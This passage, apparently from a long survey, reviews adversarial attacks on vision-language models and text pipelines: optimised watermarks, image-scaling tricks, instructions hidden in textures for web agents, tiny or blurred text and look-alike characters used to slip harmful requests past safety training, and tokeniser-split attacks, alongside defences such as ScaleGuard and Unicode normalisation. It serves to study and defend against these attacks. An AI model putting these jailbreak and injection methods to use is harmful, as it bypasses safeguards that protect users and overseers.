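All three watermarks cover exactly the same parts of the page, so neither obscured text nor the amount of noise can explain the jump in the last row. Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text readable in about 98% of viewings, with both the ordinary and the optimised watermarks.

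These attacks are untargeted. A language model graded the answers and counted any wrong, irrelevant or missing answer as a successful attack. On one page, Qwen answered "100,000,000 pounds" where the document had 26,761. An attacker could use WASP to stop a system from reading a contract, but not to make it read a particular false clause.

### How far the watermark transfers

To test transfer, Han and colleagues took pages altered using one model and gave them to another without further changes. They used 200 pages with 894 questions and again compared the result with an ordinary watermark. In the table, Mistral and Vicuna are versions of LLaVA-v1.6, an open VLM, built around different language models.

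| Source | Target | Ordinary watermark | Transferred attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | InternVL 2B | 12.06% | 50.07% | 38.01 |
| LLaVA with Mistral | LLaVA with Vicuna | 24.17% | 66.28% | 42.11 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | 6.06% | 17.09% | 11.03 |
| Qwen 7B | InternVL 8B | 9.46% | 12.29% | 2.83 |
| InternVL 8B | Qwen 7B | 5.20% | 11.35% | 6.15 |

The gain column shows how much the optimised pixels add to the effect of an ordinary watermark. In the fourth row, the watermark accounts for 9.5 of the 12.3 points, and the optimised pixels add only 2.8. When the researchers attacked InternVL directly on the same pages, the optimised pixels added 62.5 points. InternVL is therefore vulnerable to this kind of attack, and the transfer figure is low because the attack was built on a model that doesn't match InternVL. A company that tested its InternVL system only with attacks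 built on Qwen would greatly overestimate how safe the system is.

The model in the Vicuna row read pages poorly to begin with. It answered only 513 of the 894 questions correctly on clean pages, and an ordinary watermark made almost a quarter of those answers wrong. The 42-point gain is still far too large for this weakness to explain.

Transfer between the larger and smaller Qwen models was modest, with a gain less than a third as large as that between the two InternVL models. The models in each pair have the same encoder architecture, so a shared architecture is evidently not enough for strong transfer.

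### Where the watermark sits, and the size of the page

Han and colleagues also compared two watermark layouts with the same total area, one mostly over blocks of text and the other with 95% of the watermark on empty background. Attacks on Qwen succeeded 96.6% of the time with the text layout and 99.1% with the background layout. On InternVL, they succeeded 64.1% and 21.6% of the time, respectively. With random noise in the background layout, the success rate was at most 4% on either model.

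A mark in the margin can stop Qwen from reading a paragraph elsewhere on the page. The likely reason is that Qwen encodes the page as one grid, in which distant regions can influence each other. InternVL cuts the page into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, encodes each separately and adds a thumbnail of the whole page, so a mark in an empty tile may not affect text in other tiles. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did not measure the interactions. If it is right, a defence that crops or cleans only the text areas would give very different results on the two models.

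Page size had an even larger effect. The researchers shrank 96 attacked pages to keep the longer side within a set limit, then asked 403 questions about them. Each pair of figures gives the ASR for an ordinary watermark, then for the attack.

| Longest side | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 4.23% / 97.62% | 9.42% / 72.02% |
| 1,920 pixels | 7.65% / 25.33% | 10.50% / 67.40% |
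| 1,600 pixels | 6.10% / 19.63% | 10.44% / 62.91% |
| 1,280 pixels | 9.09% / 16.58% | 10.83% / 48.89% |

Only the image size changed between the first row and the second, and the attack on Qwen lost about three quarters of its success. Shrinking the page to 1,600 or 1,280 pixels weakened the attack roughly as much as switching to the smaller Qwen model did. Two companies running identical copies of Qwen could get almost opposite results from the same file if only one shrinks its uploads.

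The InternVL attack kept much more of its effect. One reason may be that InternVL always rescales a page to fit at most twelve tiles, so shrinking the image beforehand changes less of what reaches the encoder. Qwen accepts images of up to about 12.8 million pixels, so most scans reach its encoder at close to full size.

Resizing is a poor defence against an attacker who expects it. When Han and colleagues optimised the watermark for several sizes at once, success on Qwen at 1,920 pixels rose from 25.3% to 40.9%, at the cost of a fall from 97.6% to 86.0% at the original size. On InternVL at 1,280 pixels it rose from 48.9% to 63.9%. They added the Qwen version after seeing the first results, so its figures are more exploratory. (Resizing can also be an attack in itself, if an image is built to change its content when a program shrinks it.)

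### A parser that fails before it reads

Most of these experiments swap one complete system for another. An exception is the test of MinerU2.5, a model that converts page images into structured text in two stages. The layout stage locates text blocks, tables and formulas in a copy of the page resized to 1,036 by 1,036 pixels. The recognition stage then reads a crop of each block.

Han and colleagues used WASP to attack the layout stage and ran the pages through the whole parser. They scored the extracted text by normalised edit distance, where 0 is a perfect transcript and 1 is entirely wrong. Over the full set of 1,651 pages, the distance rose from 0.064 with an ordinary watermark to 0.839 with the attack.

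They then swapped the two stages' inputs between the clean and attacked versions of 200 pages. With layout decisions from the clean page and crops from the attacked page, the distance was 0.072, barely worse than for unaltered pages. With layout decisions from the attacked page and clean crops, it was 0.843. The recognition stage could still read the attacked pixels, but the layout stage had sent it the wrong parts of the page. In 37 of the 200 cases, the layout stage found nothing on the page.

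The recognition stage may not be robust, since the attack didn't target it. But the result implies that a parser with the same recognition stage and a different layout detector should resist these pages, unless its detector shares the weakness. Replacing only the recognition stage should leave the parser failing just as badly on them.

### Closed commercial models

*Omni-Attack*, a paper at the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, found that attacks can transfer from one family of VLMs to another, although the transfer results so far suggest that they rarely do. The attacks were transferred to black-box commercial models from open image encoders in the CLIP and SigLIP families, which are trained to match pictures with captions. For questions about text in an image, the researchers had a language model propose a plausible wrong answer, then tried to make the target give exactly that answer.

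When each pixel could change by up to 16 on the 255 scale, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 38.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.5%. In these tests, the noise was confined to the area around the relevant text. When the researchers optimised the whole image instead, the success rate fell to 1.5% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude. They suggest that noise across the whole image tends to alter other information in the picture.

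Halving the noise limit weakens the attack, by different amounts across models. According to PaperNotes' *Omni-Attack*, a third-party summary of the main paper, success on text questions at a limit of 8 was between 22.8% and 25.3% for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and the open model Qwen3-VL, compared with 4.3% for Claude 3.5 and 4.6% for Claude 3.7. These rates cover only the questions each model answered correctly on unaltered images. GPT-4o's 24.6% at this limit is consistent with its 38.5% at twice the noise.

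Reading was the hardest task to attack. On multiple-choice questions about ordinary pictures, the same method reached 71.8% on GPT-4.1 with the smaller amount of noise. PaperNotes says reading is harder to attack because CLIP encoders are relatively weak at text and because an image of text has fewer pixels that an attacker can usefully change.

It isn't obvious why this attack transferred between model families when WASP did not. *Omni-Attack* combined several source models and randomly cropped, padded, resized and compressed the image while building the noise, so that the attack would not depend on one encoder or one exact size. Most of the WASP transfers came from a single model at a single size. The gains of 3 and 6 points between Qwen and InternVL therefore show how a watermark tuned to one model performs on another, and a determined attacker could probably do better. However, *Omni-Attack*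 tested small text regions with a known question, so its success rates may not hold for full pages.

The commercial models in these tests are no longer current. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that an improved version of M-Attack, a transfer attack, outperforms the original on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Newer models are therefore still vulnerable to this kind of attack, but the paper concerns general images, and success on those may not predict success on documents. In the comparison that PaperNotes describes, the original M-Attack had a success rate of only 2.8% on GPT-4.1 when it had to make the model give a specific wrong answer to a question.

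### Which shared parts the results point to

Similarity between vision encoders is the most obvious explanation for strong transfer. The pairs with the strongest transfer have the same encoder architecture, and in PaperNotes' summary the choice of encoders mattered more than the number. Replacing one of three CLIP-type sources with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, lowered success on GPT-4.1 from 71.8% to 65.6%. Doubling the number of CLIP-type sources to six raised it by only 0.1 percentage points. Encoders with similar training may have better-aligned gradients, as the theory of transfer would predict. But the makers of the closed models don't disclose their encoders, so any resemblance to the source encoders is a guess, and the Qwen pair had weak transfer despite sharing an architecture.

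Tiling is another possible factor, because it seems to determine whether damage in one part of the page can affect how another part is read. Preprocessing has the strongest direct evidence, since the resizing test changed only that. Binarisation in OCRopus may be an older example of a preprocessing effect.

But these parts usually change together. Two models from one family tend to have the same encoder design, the same way of dividing the page and much of the same training data, while models from different families may share none of these. Han and colleagues say that their transfer and placement results do not isolate the cause.

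The failed transfer from Qwen to InternVL illustrates the difficulty. The attack may have failed because the two encoders represent pages differently, or because InternVL's preprocessing ruined the perturbation before it reached the encoder. InternVL fits every page into tiles before encoding it, and resizing the page removes most of the Qwen attack's effect even on Qwen itself. The InternVL attack tolerates resizing better and transferred slightly better to Qwen, as expected if preprocessing helps limit transfer, but two pairs of models are very weak evidence.

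Researchers could use the material they already have to test whether preprocessing or the encoders explain the original failure. The watermark optimised for several page sizes survives resizing better than the ordinary attack, so they could build it on Qwen and test it on InternVL. If its gain rose well above 3 points, preprocessing would be part of the cause. If it did not, the encoders would be the likelier cause, and measuring the change in InternVL's own patch vectors would show whether the watermark had affected them at all.

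## Experiments on resizing, rendering and image compression

When a program shrinks an image, it replaces each block of pixels with a single pixel, and its rule for setting that pixel's value determines how much of a perturbation remains. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel in a 4 by 4 block of plain grey by 200. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one of the 16 pixels, so the output rises by 200 if it copies the altered pixel and by 0 otherwise. Area scaling averages the whole block, so the output rises by 200/16 = 12.5 wherever the altered pixel lies. The pipeline's Jacobian therefore has an entry of 1 for the copied pixel and 0 for the others under nearest-neighbour scaling, and 1/16 for every pixel under area scaling.

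Two libraries can resize an image differently under the same named setting. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, compared the source code of three common imaging libraries. "Bilinear" scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow used a filter two pixels wide, however much the image shrank. In Pillow the filter widened with the scaling ratio, to eight pixels in this example. OpenCV would therefore average the four central pixels of the block and pass on 50 if the altered pixel is one of them, or nothing if it isn't. Pillow would pass on between about 5 and 10 wherever in the block the altered pixel is, plus a little to neighbouring output pixels. Two services could therefore run the same model at the same image size and nominal setting but give it different images.

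### Images that change when they shrink

*Image-scaling attacks* alter only the pixels that a scaler weights most heavily, so a person sees one picture and the model receives another. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) demonstrated such attacks on cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, whose exact scaling settings were hidden.

Quiring and colleagues worked out when an image-scaling attack can go unnoticed. If the filter is σ pixels wide and the image shrinks by a factor of β in each direction, at most (σ/β)² of the original pixels affect the result. With a two-pixel filter and a factor of 8, that is at most 1/16 of the pixels, so the attacker can leave the rest unchanged. In a test, 36 volunteers missed most of the attack images for OpenCV and TensorFlow when β exceeded 5. They always spotted the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters, because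 the attacker had to change so many pixels.

An image-scaling attack requires no knowledge of the model, because the shrunken image can be a clear picture of whatever the attacker chooses. It should transfer to any model that uses the same scaler and output size, but it may fail on the same model with a different scaler.

An unknown pipeline hinders attacks aimed at the model itself only until the attacker works out what it does. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Sitawarin and colleagues studied attackers who see only a classifier's final label. Adding one preprocessing step made the best existing attacks up to seven times less effective. The researchers then identified the step from the system's outputs, usually within a few hundred queries, and attacks that accounted for it worked as well as they did on the model without preprocessing.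 An attacker can reuse what those queries reveal to attack many later images.

### Hidden instructions for vision-language models

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) applied the idea to VLMs. Its program altered large images, sent them to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the replies to choose the next alteration. The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt. However, the results list 87 and 91 successes out of 100 for two search methods, and no figure for the non-adaptive baseline. The measure of success also seems to include any unintended answer, yet there is no control with random noise. Success stayed between 86% and 92% across interpolation methods, but the paper doesn't say whether the same altered images worked with every method or the program ran a new search for each. *Chameleon* used only 20 images and one model, so it provides little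 evidence about transfer.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used a different mechanism. An image generator built the words of an instruction into the coarse structure of a busy texture, such as foliage or woven fabric. At 512 by 512 pixels the texture obscures the words, but shrinking the image removes the fine detail and leaves the words. An attack counted as successful only if the model did not report the instruction at full size and did report it at 64 by 64 pixels.

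The researchers chose their training images using an open Qwen model, then fixed a set of 300 test images before showing them to four closed models. The baseline is QR-Monster, an existing generator that hides text-like patterns in pictures.

| Target | Baseline, 64 pixels | New attack, 64 pixels | New attack, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.33% | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.33% | 57.67% | 30.7% |
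| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47.67% | 62.67% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.00% | 54.33% | 7.0% |
| Average | 41.08% | 58.75% | 17.68% |

The attack worked almost as well on the other three model families as on Qwen, whereas the optimised watermark WASP barely transferred between Qwen and InternVL. This is probably because the shrunken image contains real words, which any model that reads text well can recognise. WASP instead depends on how one encoder responds to noise.

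The attack weakens quickly at larger final sizes. Average success was 6.85% at 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336, and few services shrink a page to 64 pixels. But every image started at 512 pixels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the final size from that of the reduction ratio. If success depends on the eightfold reduction from 512 to 64, a 4,096-pixel scan reduced to 512 would also be at risk. Zhao and colleagues did not claim that people would overlook the words.

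The agent seldom followed the hidden instruction, even when it read it. When the researchers put the images on web pages, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden text in 67.67% of trials, compared with 37.33% for the baseline images. It took a harmful action in only 4% of trials, compared with 2.33% for the baseline images.

### Different images that become identical

Shrinking can also erase a difference between images. Suppose two scans are identical except that one has an extra stripe, made of columns that are alternately 20 levels lighter and darker than the background. A person can see the stripe, but a scaler that averages each pair of columns cancels it, so the model receives the same input for both scans.

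In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) proved that if a question has opposite correct answers for the two images, any model will be right exactly half the time on average over the pair. A stronger model, longer reasoning or an instruction to look again won't help, because the model has no information that distinguishes the images. Only new input from the original, such as a higher-resolution crop, could reveal the difference.

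They also worked out when such pairs exist. Many scalers use whole-number weights, so the resize is an exact matrix *K*, and a change *v* disappears if *Kv* = 0. A matrix that shrinks an image has more columns than rows, so a non-zero solution in whole numbers always exists. But the solution is usable only if it changes no pixel by more than 255, the limit for an 8-bit image. When a bicubic filter halves an image, the smallest solution changes no pixel by more than 3. When the same filter shrinks an image by a factor of 1.5, every solution away from the borders needs a change of more than 5 billion.

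Of 20 bicubic configurations based on released models, the 17 with whole-number ratios allowed such pairs. The other three, with ratios of 1.5 and 2.5, did not. This rules out the kind of exact cancellation the researchers construct for those three, although rounding could still make two particular images produce the same output.

The experimental results matched the theory's predictions. All 45 image pairs built for three models became identical after preprocessing, and none of the 147 controls did. One of the models receives a page as nine tiles at half size and a thumbnail at one-sixth size, so the differences within each of its 20 pairs had to cancel at both scales.

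These pairs transfer perfectly between models that share a resize, but can fail when the filter changes. A pattern built for Pillow's bicubic filter also vanished under its bilinear filter, but not under Lanczos, another common filter. Natural images rarely meet the conditions. None of 200 benchmark images had a size that gave a whole-number ratio, although an attacker can choose the size of the file. After the researchers resized the images, only 8 could carry clearly legible marks.

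### Small, blurred and rotated text

Text that a person can barely read may be too small for a model. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) drew 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They varied the font size and the condition of the image, and counted how often each of four VLMs complied. The table also shows the compliance rate for the same requests sent as typed text. The blurred text was 20 pixels high.

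| Model | Typed text | 20 pixels | 8 pixels | 6 pixels | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 16.4% | 10.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 73.8% | 67.9% | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 40.8% | 23.9% | 25.2% |

Success rises steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levels off. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) found a similar threshold for instructions placed inside pictures. Almost no attempts succeeded below a certain font scale, and 303 of 800 succeeded at the largest scale tested.

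A service's choice of resolution can move ordinary print across this threshold. Ten-point type on an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch is about 18 pixels high. Shrinking the page to 362 pixels wide, as OpenAI's "low" detail setting would, reduces the type to about 6 pixels high.

Rotating the text by 30 degrees cut the attack success rate on Mistral from 74.5% to 37.7% and left GPT-4o's unchanged at about 6%. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as less affected than Mistral, but its rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3%, a slightly larger proportional drop than Mistral's.

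A low rate in this table may mean that the model couldn't read the request or that it read the request and refused. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, separated the two. They took 50 requests that had failed on GPT-4o and Claude as degraded images, and added noise designed to make four open encoders represent each image more like its text. With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o's reading failures fell from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one attack succeeded. The noise made more of the requests readable to GPT-4o, but its safety training led it to refuse most of those it could read.

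The success rate on Claude with heavily blurred text rose from 0% to 28%, mostly because Claude could now read the text. Some of that rise may be due to chance, because the researchers had selected requests that failed the first time and don't report rerunning them without the noise. The same method lowered the success rate on Mistral in three of the five conditions.

### Damage without an attacker

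Scans are often blurred or badly lit even when nobody has tampered with them. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) used OCR-Robust, a set of 812 images with questions, to measure how such damage affects accuracy. They tested 18 systems under five kinds of damage, including motion blur and misaligned colours, each at three strengths. Their *worst-case retention* is a system's accuracy under the most harmful of these 15 conditions divided by its accuracy on clean images.

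Average worst-case retention was 0.826 for documents, receipts and similar images, but 0.676 for charts, tables and geometry diagrams. GPT-5.2 answered 74.7% of the document questions correctly on clean images and retained 0.799 of that accuracy, which brought it down to about 60%. Without a random control like WASP's, a 15-point drop in GPT-5.2's accuracy under an attack that visibly degrades the page may therefore reflect only the kind of damage a bad scan would cause. The share of questions with newly wrong answers could be larger than 15%, because damage also turns some wrong answers right and retention measures only the net change.

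The input route affected accuracy even with the same language model. GPT-5.1 kept 0.882 of its accuracy on documents when it saw the images, but only 0.753 when it worked from a transcript by the OCR model PaddleOCR-VL. If the OCR model misreads a digit, the language model has no image to check it against. Cheng and colleagues tested only one OCR engine, and a better one might narrow the gap.

Damage from separate steps can also compound. Pixelation and artificial snow together lowered GPT-5.1's score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. A pipeline that both shrinks and recompresses a page may therefore perform worse than expected from testing each step alone.

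### Resizing and recompression as defences

Whether resizing, rendering or compression helps depends on where the attack puts its signal. Noise tuned to one image size, such as WASP's, is the easiest to disrupt, but an attacker who optimises for several sizes recovers some of the lost effectiveness. Judging by Wang and colleagues' tests of purifiers, compression is probably no safer against an attacker who plans for it.

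A better scaling algorithm, such as area scaling, defends well against image-scaling attacks. Quiring and colleagues designed new attacks for area scaling, and all of them produced the intended small image, but they overwrote so much of the large image that the tampering was obvious. A filter that rebuilds the pixels the scaler weights most heavily from their neighbours also withstood attacks, and unlike area scaling it almost always restored the classifier's original answer. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) found in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that detectors can reliably catch attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker adapts.

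*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) nevertheless found most scaling defences ineffective when an attack targets the scaler, the defence and the model together. The results are compatible because an attacker who wants to replace the whole picture has to control every output pixel, while one who also exploits the model's weaknesses needs only a small disturbance to survive scaling. Area scaling also doesn't protect against pairs of images that become identical after scaling, since averaging cancels the difference between them. Recompressing the file as a JPEG can break the exact match, but it doesn't guarantee that the lost detail becomes readable.

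Words hidden in an image's coarse structure survive almost any filter that leaves the page legible. Zhao and colleagues tried a different resampling method, JPEG compression, blurring, a median filter and random masking, and the attack's success rate stayed between 67% and 69%, compared with 68% without a defence. Their detector, ScaleGuard, worked better. It compares the same image at several sizes and rejects it if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. This cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 clean images. After one round of retraining against the detector, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it.

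One round against an adaptive attacker is a mild test, and ScaleGuard has to examine ten versions of every image. The success rates also depend heavily on the judge. Without a defence, the main judge counted 61.4% of attacks as successes, while a stricter judge counted only 15.7%. The stricter judge's rate fell to 5.7% with ScaleGuard.

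## Experiments with altered characters and different tokenisers

On the text-extraction route, an attacker changes character codes instead of pixels, and the effect depends partly on the model's tokeniser. A tokeniser can represent text only as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called its vocabulary.

### Tokeniser families

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes three common methods of building a vocabulary. *Byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 use, starts from single characters or bytes. It repeatedly finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a training text and joins it into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order, so a common word usually ends up as one token.

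*WordPiece* also merges pairs, but it picks the merge that most increases the likelihood of the training text, which favours tokens that occur together more often than expected by chance. *Unigram* instead starts with a very large vocabulary and removes the tokens that contribute least to that likelihood. A few models, such as ByT5, use single bytes as tokens.

Tokenisers also differ in how they handle a character missing from their vocabulary. Most current ones encode it as bytes, so the model still receives the information. The WordPiece tokeniser of mBERT, an older multilingual model, replaces the whole word containing it with an "unknown" marker. It did this to the correctly spelled Turkish word "ineğin" but split the misspelling "inekin" into two ordinary pieces.

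### One Cyrillic letter in two tokenisers

Suppose an invoice contains the word "amount" with a Cyrillic а as its first letter. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) points out that UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, uses one byte for an ordinary Latin letter and two for a Cyrillic letter. In hexadecimal, the Latin a is the byte 61 and the Cyrillic а is the bytes D0 B0.

ByT5 therefore splits the ordinary word into six tokens and the altered word into seven, and the last five are the same in both. The alteration affects more of the word under BPE. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) describes a vocabulary with one token for a space followed by D0 and another for B0, but none for all three bytes together. With that vocabulary, the altered word begins with two tokens, neither of which is a letter. The rest becomes, at best, the token "mount", an English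 word with an unrelated meaning.

Changing a few characters can affect many tokens. In *SilverSpeak*, Creo and Pudasaini (2024) give an example in which replacing 10% of the characters changed 70% of the tokenisation. They say this happens because the texts used to build tokenisers rarely mix alphabets within a word, so the tokeniser has no long token that fits.

### What normalisation removes

The NFC form of Unicode normalisation merges only equivalent encodings of the same character, while NFKC also replaces stylistic variants. *Stringalign* (2026), a tool for scoring transcriptions, gives the example of the Gothic letter 𝔗, which NFKC turns into a plain T and NFC leaves unchanged. Neither form changes the Cyrillic а, which Unicode treats as a separate letter from the Latin a.

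*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect or remove hidden watermarks made of look-alike and invisible characters. One method flags words that mix scripts. Another, skeleton mapping, replaces each character on Unicode's list of confusables with a stand-in shared by its look-alikes. Combined with NFKC-style folding and the removal of invisible characters, skeleton mapping erased the watermark in all 40 language varieties tested. It should also stop most look-alike attacks on the text route, provided the characters are on the list.

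Such cleaning can damage documents that contain no attack. *Data interference* (2025) notes that NFKC can irreversibly change meaning because it turns subscripts into ordinary digits. It does the same to superscripts, so 10² becomes 102. The stricter kind of mixed-script detection also strips Latin words from text in other scripts. The risk from look-alike attacks varies by language, since Latin, Cyrillic and Greek share many letter shapes and other scripts have far fewer look-alikes, so a test on English documents may overstate the risk for Khmer ones.

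### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

Comparing the tokenisers of existing models is difficult because the models also differ in size and training. Altıntaş and colleagues avoided this problem by training 14 models of about a billion parameters each. The models had the same design, starting values and training data, but each used the tokeniser of a different well-known model. The researchers then tested them on altered versions of simple multiple-choice questions. The table gives the fall in accuracy as a share of each model's accuracy on the unaltered questions. "Styled characters" are variants such as letters in circles.

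| Tokeniser | Family | Normalisation | Look-alikes | Styled characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | Unigram | NFKC | 3% | 11% |
| Phi-3 | BPE | None | 3% | 55% |
| ByT5 | Bytes | None | 6% | 53% |
| mBERT | WordPiece | None | 8% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | BPE | None | 14% | 55% |
| Aya | BPE | NFC | 28% | 58% |
| Average of all 14 | | | 11% | 53% |

XGLM is the only one of the 14 models that uses NFKC and the only one that handles styled characters well. Its good result on look-alikes must have another cause, since NFKC doesn't change them and Phi-3 does equally well without it. Tokeniser family is also a poor guide to the results, since Phi-3 and Aya both use BPE but are at opposite ends of the range.

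The English test has only 40 basic questions, so a difference of 3% may be a single question. That could explain many of the smaller gaps, but not the one between Phi-3 and Aya. Making the model bigger helped little. With Llama 3.2's tokeniser, the average fall across all kinds of alteration was 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% at 7 billion.

Zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen, reduced accuracy by 24% in Persian but did not reduce it in Chinese. Persian writers use some of these characters to control how letters join, so a filter that deletes them all would also damage ordinary Persian text.

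### Look-alikes tested on complete models

Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, tested 15 ways of altering text on seven open models, making more than 2,800 attempts to get past their safety training. The methods included look-alike characters, invisible characters, scrambled words and encodings such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits.

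| Model | Success with look-alikes | Average over all tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 42% | 58.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 80% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 26% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 86% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56% | 64.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 10% | 18.5% |

The correlation of attack success between pairs of models averaged 0.43, which means one model's results account for only about 18% of the variation in another's. It ranged from 0.72 for encodings to 0.28 for scrambled and broken-up words. Part of the correlation may come from the requests, because all the attempts used the same ten. If some of those are easy to get past any model, the models' results will agree however the characters are altered.

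Jailbreak tests like these are poor evidence of whether models will misread documents. A model has to understand a harmful request written in look-alike characters to comply with it, whereas an attack on an invoice works when the model misreads the text. Mistral's 92% result may even be a sign that it reads look-alikes well. Mistral may also comply with many of the same requests in plain text, in which case the look-alikes would not explain the result.

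In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted homework that students could read but models would misunderstand, so that students could not simply paste it into a chatbot. Swapping characters alone mostly failed, because ChatGPT and Gemini recognised well-known textbook problems and restored the original wording, even after the researchers had changed nearly every character.

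One attack changed a detail of a textbook problem, usually a number, and wrote the new number with a rare look-alike character that the model could not identify. In a puzzle about an 8-gallon jug, for example, it replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. A person reads "6-gallon", but Gemini solved the textbook version with 8 gallons.

The method produced a wrong answer to all 69 text-only problems. It took an average of 1.54 attempts and 3.09 changed characters on ChatGPT, and 1.67 attempts and 3.01 characters on Gemini. It also worked on Claude, but only a few problems were tried there. The 100% success rate means little because attempts continued until one succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of working, the averages would imply success rates of about 65% per attempt on ChatGPT and 60% on Gemini. Attempts were counted separately for each model, so the results don't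 show how often the same altered problem produced wrong answers from both ChatGPT and Gemini.

At least one problem on each model needed no changed characters, apparently because the rewording was enough. Running every reworded problem in ordinary characters would show how much the look-alikes add. More look-alikes were not always better. When the researchers replaced several 1s in a series with the same look-alike of 7, ChatGPT interpreted the symbol as π and used that reading consistently in its analysis, but when they replaced only one, it treated the symbol as a display error and solved the original problem.

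### Random splits and worst-case splits

A tokeniser normally splits a text in one fixed way, but its vocabulary allows many others. "Revolution" might be one token, or it might be "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three instruction-tuned models randomly split text, which had not been part of their training. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer requests. Versions of Llama and OLMo without it produced garbled text when the researchers split the input into single characters. Zheng and colleagues think that models process oddly split text as if it were misspelled, and that untuned models then produce similar misspellings.

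Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a much worse result in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on a multiple-choice game about the letters in words, and it scored 94%. For each question, they then searched for the token split that most favoured a wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 6.1%. When they fine-tuned the model on randomly split text instead, it scored 69.6% under the same attack.

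The two results are consistent because one comes from typical splits and the other from the worst splits a search can find. On random splits, Steger and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuned model lost 29.8 points, about a third of its loss on splits found by the search. A model can handle nearly every split and still be easy to attack. If it failed on one split in a hundred, a test on random splits would show 99% accuracy, but an attacker who tried 500 random splits would have a better than 99% chance of finding a failure.

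The task matters too, since a game about letters depends directly on how the tokeniser divides a word. Steger and colleagues also tested a larger Llama model without fine-tuning it, and random splits lowered its score by 13.6 points on the letter game but only 1.9 points on questions about physical common sense. Reading a supplier's reference number is probably more like the letter game than the common-sense questions.

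The 6.1% is a worst case for an attacker with direct access to the tokens. Somebody who can only submit a document can't choose the splits, because the service's own tokeniser makes them, and has to find wording that splits badly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, did this in English by leaving out spaces, so that "movestable" split into "move" and "stable" where a reader sees "moves table". Chinese has no spaces between words, so such wording can occur in normal-looking sentences. Look-alike characters can also change the splits, but they change the letters too, which neither Zheng's nor Steger's team did.

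Token sequences that no text can produce have also distorted measurements of attack success. Many attack programs search over tokens, but a user of a hosted model can send only text, which the service tokenises again. If the end of the request and the start of the attack merge into one token, the model never receives the sequence that the program found. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for jailbreak tests, checks for such merges over the whole conversation, whereas earlier toolkits checked only the attack text. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older checks could not be sent as text. Fixing this and other tokenisation errors raised the measured attack success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, data and attack algorithms. As with Jiang and Chen's two software libraries, a gap between two reported success rates may therefore come from the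 software rather than the models.

### When a model rewrites what it reads

Rendering and OCR usually turn a Cyrillic look-alike back into a Latin letter, but OCR can also introduce look-alikes. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) lists 359 look-alike events in its test set for Uzbek, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. In a PDF, the font's mapping table can also make the stored characters differ from the drawn ones.

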